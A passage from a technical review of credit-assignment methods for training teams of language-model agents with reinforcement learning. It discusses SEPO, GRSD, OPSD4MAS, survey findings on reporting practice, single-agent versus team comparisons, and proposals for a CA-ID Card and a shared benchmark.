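SEPO, which Li and colleagues propose alongside CCPO, takes this approach with a Thinker and a Solver. A correct answer is worth +1 and a wrong one −1. Each agent rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale. The program mixes an agent's own rating with its partner's, then calculates that agent's share of the two agents' total. With the default weight of 0.2,

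reward = result × (1 + 0.2 × (share − average share in the sampling group))

The factor stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so no rating can turn a failure into a success. If the Thinker's share is 0.6 and its average is 0.5, it gets +1.02 for a right answer and −1.02 for a wrong one.

A higher rating therefore means more blame when the team fails, which is reasonable if ratings measure influence. But if the Thinker reasons well and both agents rate its reasoning highly, the Thinker takes more of the blame when the Solver makes a mistake.

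The small weight also protects less than it seems to. When every run in a sampling group is right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as it does with process rewards, so the ratings alone determine what the Thinker learns.

Li and colleagues compared SEPO with a shared reward on five maths benchmarks and three pairs of models, using GSPO, which normalizes rewards as GRPO does. SEPO scored higher in six of the 15 comparisons, lower in three and the same in six. The changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. Both extremes were on AMC23, which has few problems, and each figure comes from one training run. They did not test random ratings in place of the agents' own, so the gains may not come from the agents' judgement.

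### Group-Reflective Self-Distillation: adjusting credit by a tenth

Two methods from 2026 use reflections instead of ratings to work out which parts of a run should get more credit. Both rely on self-distillation, in which the same model computes a message's probability twice, once with extra information and once without, and the difference becomes a training signal.

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a single agent:

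1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and a program checks each result.
2. The agent reads each run along with its result and writes down which turns mattered and why.
3. A frozen copy of the agent compares the notes on successes with those on failures and writes a short list of things to do and avoid.
4. The frozen copy calculates how probable each turn was with and without the list.
5. In a successful run, a turn gets more credit if the list makes it more probable. In a failed run, a turn gets more blame if the list makes it less probable.

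The adjustment multiplies the run's GRPO advantage by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, so a turn in a run with an advantage of +1 gets between +0.9 and +1.1. The program divides each change in probability by the average size of such changes for the task. Any turn whose change is more than a fifth of that average gets the full 10%, up or down, so the method mostly sorts turns into two classes.

Unlike SEPO, it makes this adjustment after dividing by the standard deviation, and only when a sampling group contains both successes and failures. This prevents the reflections from dominating when the results are all the same.

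| Model | ALFWorld, GRPO → GRSD | Search questions, GRPO → GRSD | WebShop, GRPO → GRSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4 → 92.2 | 43.7 → 43.8 | 64.4 → 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.0 → 86.7 | 42.1 → 46.2 | 65.6 → 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.3 → 92.2 | 46.6 → 50.5 | 74.2 → 82.8 |

The GRSD method scored higher every time. The gains are large for a change of at most a tenth, but GRSD also trains the agent to write better reflections, which a fixed outside model scores from 0 to 3. Turning off that training limited the later gains in the ALFWorld tests with the 1.7B model.

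The comparison between runs also mattered. ALFWorld success was 88.3% without notes on failures. It was 85.9%, close to plain GRPO, with one adjustment for a whole run instead of one per turn. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that the credit is causal. The list draws on the same run it is then used to grade, so an incidental habit of successful runs can earn extra credit.

### OPSD4MAS: learning from what teammates said later

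In a team, agents often explain in later messages what was wrong with an earlier one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, use those explanations as the extra information. Their method, OPSD4MAS, trains a solver and a verifier, each acting as its own teacher. *MAS-OPD* addresses a similar problem with a separate teacher model.

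An outside model reads up to four messages that follow the one in question and extracts individual facts. In one run, a later message pointed out that 13 × 163 is 2119, not 2123, and gave the correct factors, 11 × 193. The credit for each token of the earlier message is

log-probability with the facts − log-probability without them

If the facts raise a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the token gets a credit of +0.69. If they lower it from 0.2 to 0.05, it gets −1.39. The program adds this credit to the ordinary GRPO update, with a weight that falls during training. The checked result stays the same. But because the program adds the credit instead of multiplying by it, a token's total credit can have the opposite sign to its run's.

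Teammates can be wrong, so two filters choose the facts. One ranks them by whether runs that followed a fact did better than runs that went against it. The other tests each fact by removing it, and keeps it only if its effect on the message mostly agrees with that message's advantage. One false formula for a number sequence got a perfect score in the ranking, although it gave −7/13 for a term that was defined as 1 in the question, but the removal test rejected it.

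Wang and colleagues tested the filters on three sets of competition problems:

| Extra information during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO with a baseline for each agent) | 49.6% |
| Later messages, unedited | 33.2% |
| Extracted facts | 42.6% |
| Extracted facts, ranked | 43.0% |
| Extracted facts, ranked and filtered | 64.9% |

Training with raw conversation worked much worse than training without conversation. Nearly all the benefit depends on the last filter, which ties the facts to the checked result.

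Across six benchmarks, the full method raised average accuracy from 55.5% with plain GRPO to 64.3%, mostly through gains of 14 to 18 points on the three competition sets. Plain GRPO had no outside model to read the conversations, so some of the gain may come from that model's ability to spot good corrections. CoMAS trained without an answer key and still reached 55.9% in the same tests, slightly above GRPO, so its noisy scores evidently contain some useful information.

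Wang and colleagues also checked whether extra text alone was helping. They took four versions of the model from one training run, added facts to the prompt and had the solver write its final answer again. Accuracy was 2.9 to 8.1 points higher with facts from the right question than with the same number of facts of similar length from other questions.

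## Why no method has become standard

Nearly every method in the preceding sections beat some baseline in its own paper, but none has become the usual choice for teams the way GRPO has for single models. One reason is that the methods don't all estimate the same quantity. The published results are also hard to compare, few researchers have combined methods, and the best choice varies with the task.

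### Five quantities that pass for credit

Suppose the planner in the running example writes one of its good plans, which lead to success 85% of the time. The plan's credit depends on what the method targets:

| Target | What the number measures | Methods | Value of the good plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team success | The result of the run | MAGRPO, Dr. MAS | 1 in 85% of runs, otherwise 0 |
| An agent's presence | The result minus the result without that agent | SHARP, CCPO | +0.35 |
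| A message against its alternatives | The result minus the average for the planner's plans | C3, COSAC | +0.05 |
| A judge's opinion | A language model's rating | MAPPA | Perhaps 7 out of 10 |
| Predicted progress | The change in the predicted chance of success | HiPER | +0.05 if the predictions are perfect |

Training can raise one of these numbers without raising the others. Suppose the solver comes to depend on plans, so that the solver and checker succeed only 30% of the time without one, instead of 50%. If the full team still succeeds 80% of the time, the planner's measured contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but the team is no better. A measure that compares plans with each other can fall even as the team improves. If the planner learns to write only good plans, the team's success rate rises to 85%, while the average advantage of a good plan falls from +0.05 to zero.

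*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found a small disagreement of this kind in single models trained on maths. In the setting with the most training updates, training with a process reward model gave 71.4% accuracy and training with a partial-credit rule gave 70.2%. A separate judge of reasoning quality scored the partial-credit rule higher, at 0.759 compared with 0.746 for the process reward model.

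The targets of these methods are easy to confuse. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes C3 as replacing a message with a default and having a language model estimate what would have followed. In Chen and colleagues' paper, C3 instead samples other messages from the same agent and runs the later agents on them. The survey's version would have a different target, and its scores would rest on much weaker evidence.

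### What 42 papers report

The same survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a way to assign credit. Zhang audited the full text of 42 of those 56. Fifteen of the 42 are about reasoning by a single model, 23 are about agents or a mixture of settings, and only 4 are about teams.

| What the paper reports | Papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison with a method that scores whole runs | 40 |
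| A test of the credit method's own effect | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19, and 21 more in part |
| The extra cost of assigning credit, as a number | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |

Almost all of the 42 papers have some evidence that their method helped in their own set-up, but far fewer show that it would help again. Only 1 of the 15 reasoning papers and 9 of the other 27 repeated the training. Another 7 repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much one trained model's score varies but not whether a second training run would produce an equally good model. Half of the 42 reported no measure of uncertainty. Zhang did not choose the papers at random, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

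An earlier version of the survey had a table of reported gains. Zhang removed it because it listed only positive results and the papers differ too much in their models, data, budgets, task versions and checks to compare. Such a table can mislead readers. On ALFWorld, for example, a new method that reaches 87% leads PPO by more than 30 points or by less than 2, depending on which paper's PPO score the table uses.

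### Is the team better than one trained agent?

A team can also score higher just because it does more work. Zhang's survey of orchestration points out that a benchmark measuring only success can't separate better coordination from extra computing power. Some papers train a single agent for comparison, but not always with equal resources. In M-GRPO, for example, the team of agents used twice as many GPUs as the single agent.

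Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made the comparison with a trained single agent their main question. They trained three kinds of team on maths and code, using three sizes of Qwen3. Every agent received the team reward, and the baselines were separate for each role, as in Dr. MAS. The table shows how far the maths teams with separately trained roles were ahead of one answer from a trained single agent, in percentage points:

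| Team | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, and an evaluator that can ask for another attempt | +8.2 | +7.6 | +8.6 |
| Three voters and an aggregator | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Orchestrator, three workers and a synthesizer | +4.7 | +5.5 | +1.4 |

These teams write several texts for each one the single agent writes, so Zeng and colleagues also ran a control in which the model they had trained alone filled every role of each team. This control matched or beat the trained voting and worker teams. Only the generator and evaluator team, with each role trained separately, beat the control, and it did so on maths at every model size and on code at the two smaller sizes.

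Even that gain came partly from the extra tokens that retries allowed. Each maths response was capped at 5,120 tokens, and the evaluator had mainly learned to send back those that hit the cap. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that retried every cut-off response did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting the single agent write one longer response closed most of the gap. But the generator had also learned something, because at 1.7B it clearly outperformed the single agent under the same retry rule, though it used more turns.

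To test the effect of credit assignment in a voting team, Zeng and colleagues rewarded each voter for its own answer instead of the team's. The voters were still less accurate than a model trained alone, so the shared reward was not the main reason for their weakness. They trained each set-up once, without matching tokens or computing power, and used no tools or models larger than 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to large research teams of agents.

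Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. With three families of models, single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that require several linked facts. They argue that this happens because an agent's summary can lose information about the original material but can't add any. A team should therefore catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, or when the team gets more computing power. Kimi K2.5's results on BrowseComp fit this account, since most of the swarm's lead disappeared when the single agent could discard old context.

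### Mostly one level at a time

According to Zhang's May 2026 survey, most methods introduce something new at one level, such as the agent or the turn, and use standard techniques at the others. Of the 84 works it covers, 15 mix several kinds of reward. Six of these attach signals to agents, four to roles, four to turns and one to the orchestrator, but none to individual messages. C3 is the only work in the survey that estimates what would have happened with a different message.

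In principle, one could train an orchestrator with a critic, compare messages as C3 does, and give each agent its own baseline as in Dr. MAS. Zhang found no published system that does all three. One concern is double counting. Suppose an orchestrator calls a checker, and the checker's correction turns a failure into a success. The call and the correction might each get a credit of +1 for the same improvement. This needn't cause trouble if separate models make the two decisions, since each decision was necessary. But if one model plays both roles, the improvement gets twice the weight in that model's update.

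Gains from different methods may not add up either. Zhang argues that detailed rewards and careful credit assignment can do the same job. If a reward already identifies the useful step, a credit method has less to add, so one that helps when only the final answer is rewarded might add little to a system with good process rewards. In SHARP's small test, however, two kinds of credit helped more together than separately, which hints at the reverse.

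The standard techniques can themselves change how credit is spread. When Zeng and colleagues trained teams that share one model, their program averaged the update over the tokens of each message. A 40-token verdict would therefore count as much as a 4,000-token solution, and each of its tokens would have 100 times the weight. On maths, the agents that made the final decision wrote much less than the others and took a disproportionate share of the update, while the agents that solved the problems learned slowly. When a voting team's messages were reweighted by length, the team learned almost as fast as one with separate models, reached about the same peak, and then declined as that team had. A default setting like this could easily determine which of two credit methods performs better in a comparison.

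The evidence for Zhang's hypothesis that richer rewards bring smaller gains is thin. The survey contrasts MALT and SHARP with Dr. MAS and Puppeteer, but MALT computes all its scores from final answers, so its reward hardly counts as rich. SHARP scored about 2 points higher than its closest competitor, while Dr. MAS mostly gained 2 to 4 points over GRPO on different tasks. Designers also set the weights of mixed rewards by hand, so poor weights may explain a disappointing result. Testing the hypothesis would require adding rewards to the same team one at a time, with a fixed budget.

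### When precise credit is worth its cost

The teams that most need precise credit are often the ones where it is hardest to measure. A two-agent maths team has an answer key, runs that take little compute, and a written record from which a program can restart it exactly. Almost any of the methods would work for it, but a shared score is hard to improve on in such a small team. A swarm of 50 agents writing a market report has a much noisier shared score, but it has no answer key, uses websites that change, and may take hours to run. A check also has to be sound, as Vaid's experiment with a faulty test showed.

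Even when exact restarts are possible, they compete with ordinary runs for the same budget. Suppose ten agents act in sequence, and each adds an independent contribution with the same variance to the team reward. We can spend ten messages on one complete run, which gives a noisy reading of every agent's contribution. Or we can restart before one agent and use each restart to credit only that agent:

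| Use of ten messages | Readings | Teammates adding noise to each reading | Readings divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete run | 10, one per agent | 9 | 1.1 |
| Restarts before agent 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Restarts before agent 8 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Restarts before agent 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Restarts before agent 10 | 10 | 0 | No noise |

By this measure, restarts are worthwhile only for the last three agents. C3's nested tree does better because it uses each continuation to credit more than one agent. This may partly explain why C3 did well with the tree and poorly without it.

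Zhang found no systematic answer to whether more runs with crude credit are better than fewer runs with precise credit, but expects precise credit to become more worthwhile as runs get longer. The table gives a reason for caution about this prediction because, although longer chains make the shared score noisier, restarting them from an early point also takes more compute and leaves more agents to add noise afterwards.

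Wilhelm and Kao ran the closest matched-budget experiment, counting the computation for generating answers, updating the model and scoring the results. A process reward model uses part of a fixed budget to read answers. In the runs that did best on their own training reward, updates took about 72% of the budget with rule-based rewards but 44% with the process reward model. The best accuracy for each of the five kinds of reward was between 69.8% and 71.4%. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer feedback that takes more computation or feedback that takes less. It also tested single models, so it can't settle the question for teams.

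Another way to use a budget is to concentrate runs where they are most informative. *TRACE* (2026) starts extra continuations from problems and partial runs that are likely to lead to both successes and failures. This produces more mixed results than spreading the same number of runs evenly. GRPO learns only from mixed results, so this uses the budget better even when credit assignment is crude.

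Zhang has turned considerations like these into a decision tree for choosing a method. The tree picked the published method in all six cases Zhang tried, but all six methods were already in the survey. The result shows that the tree is consistent with the survey, but it is little evidence of how well the tree would guide a new project.

### The CA-ID Card

To make claims about credit easier to compare, Zhang proposes that papers include a CA-ID Card, a form with six fields. For a plan that C3 has scored, it might look like this:

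| Field | What the paper must declare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and target | What gets credit, and compared with what | A plan, compared with other plans from the same planner |
| State | What was the same before each alternative | The full written record, with no tools or hidden notes |
| Source of the comparison | Real re-runs, matched records or a model's estimate | Real re-runs |
| What happens next | Who continues, for how long, and how scoring works | The current solver and checker finish, and a program checks the answer |
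| Coverage and uncertainty | Which alternatives occurred, how often, and the margin of error | Four plans with 16 continuations each, and confidence intervals |
| Use in training | How the credit enters the update | As the advantage of every token in the plan |

The fields come with tests that could undermine the claim, such as checking whether the conclusion survives a different choice of alternatives, or comparing a judge's scores with real re-runs on a sample of messages. Zhang also separates evidence into four levels. Re-runs from a restored state are the strongest, followed by past records under stated assumptions, a model's account of what would have happened, and scores that only predict success or stand in for it. A method at the lowest level may still train a team well, but its scores don't show who caused the result.

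The card would have made the confusion over C3 easier to spot, but it can't make a weak estimate accurate. Independent authors and reviewers have not yet tested whether it works in practice.

### A shared benchmark

Existing benchmarks cover only parts of the problem. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick the better of two responses at individual steps of an agent's task. The best of the models tested, which date from 2024, scored 61.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Repeating the test with current models would show how well they judge single steps, but not whether their scores match each agent's contribution to a team.

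Zhang proposes tasks designed for measuring credit. In some, a program could save the state before a decisive choice and try several options from that state. In others, researchers would change a role, a message or the combination of agents. Researchers could then compare the credits each method assigns with the measured effects before using those credits for training.

A second test would train the same model on the same data with the same budget and change only the credit method. Both tests are necessary, because better estimates don't guarantee better training. For example, Ben-Gal and Tong's less noisy estimate improved a team of three agents no more than a shared score.

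For teams, Zhang's orchestration survey recommends measuring success, the time saved by parallel work, the quality of collaboration and coordination overhead. No open benchmark in the survey's collection measured all four as of May 2026. Zhang also recommends running the same task with different team structures, publishing complete records, and reporting results separately for runs of about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Most academic tests have used runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Kimi K2.5 can take up to 1,500.

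If researchers adopted these proposals, they could find out whether C3 or COSAC trains a given team better with the same compute, and whether CCPO's mixed results come from its method or from chance. They could also test whether adding process rewards makes careful credit assignment unnecessary. But a shared benchmark would need tasks that can be scored reliably, so its results might not apply to essays, advice or open-ended research.
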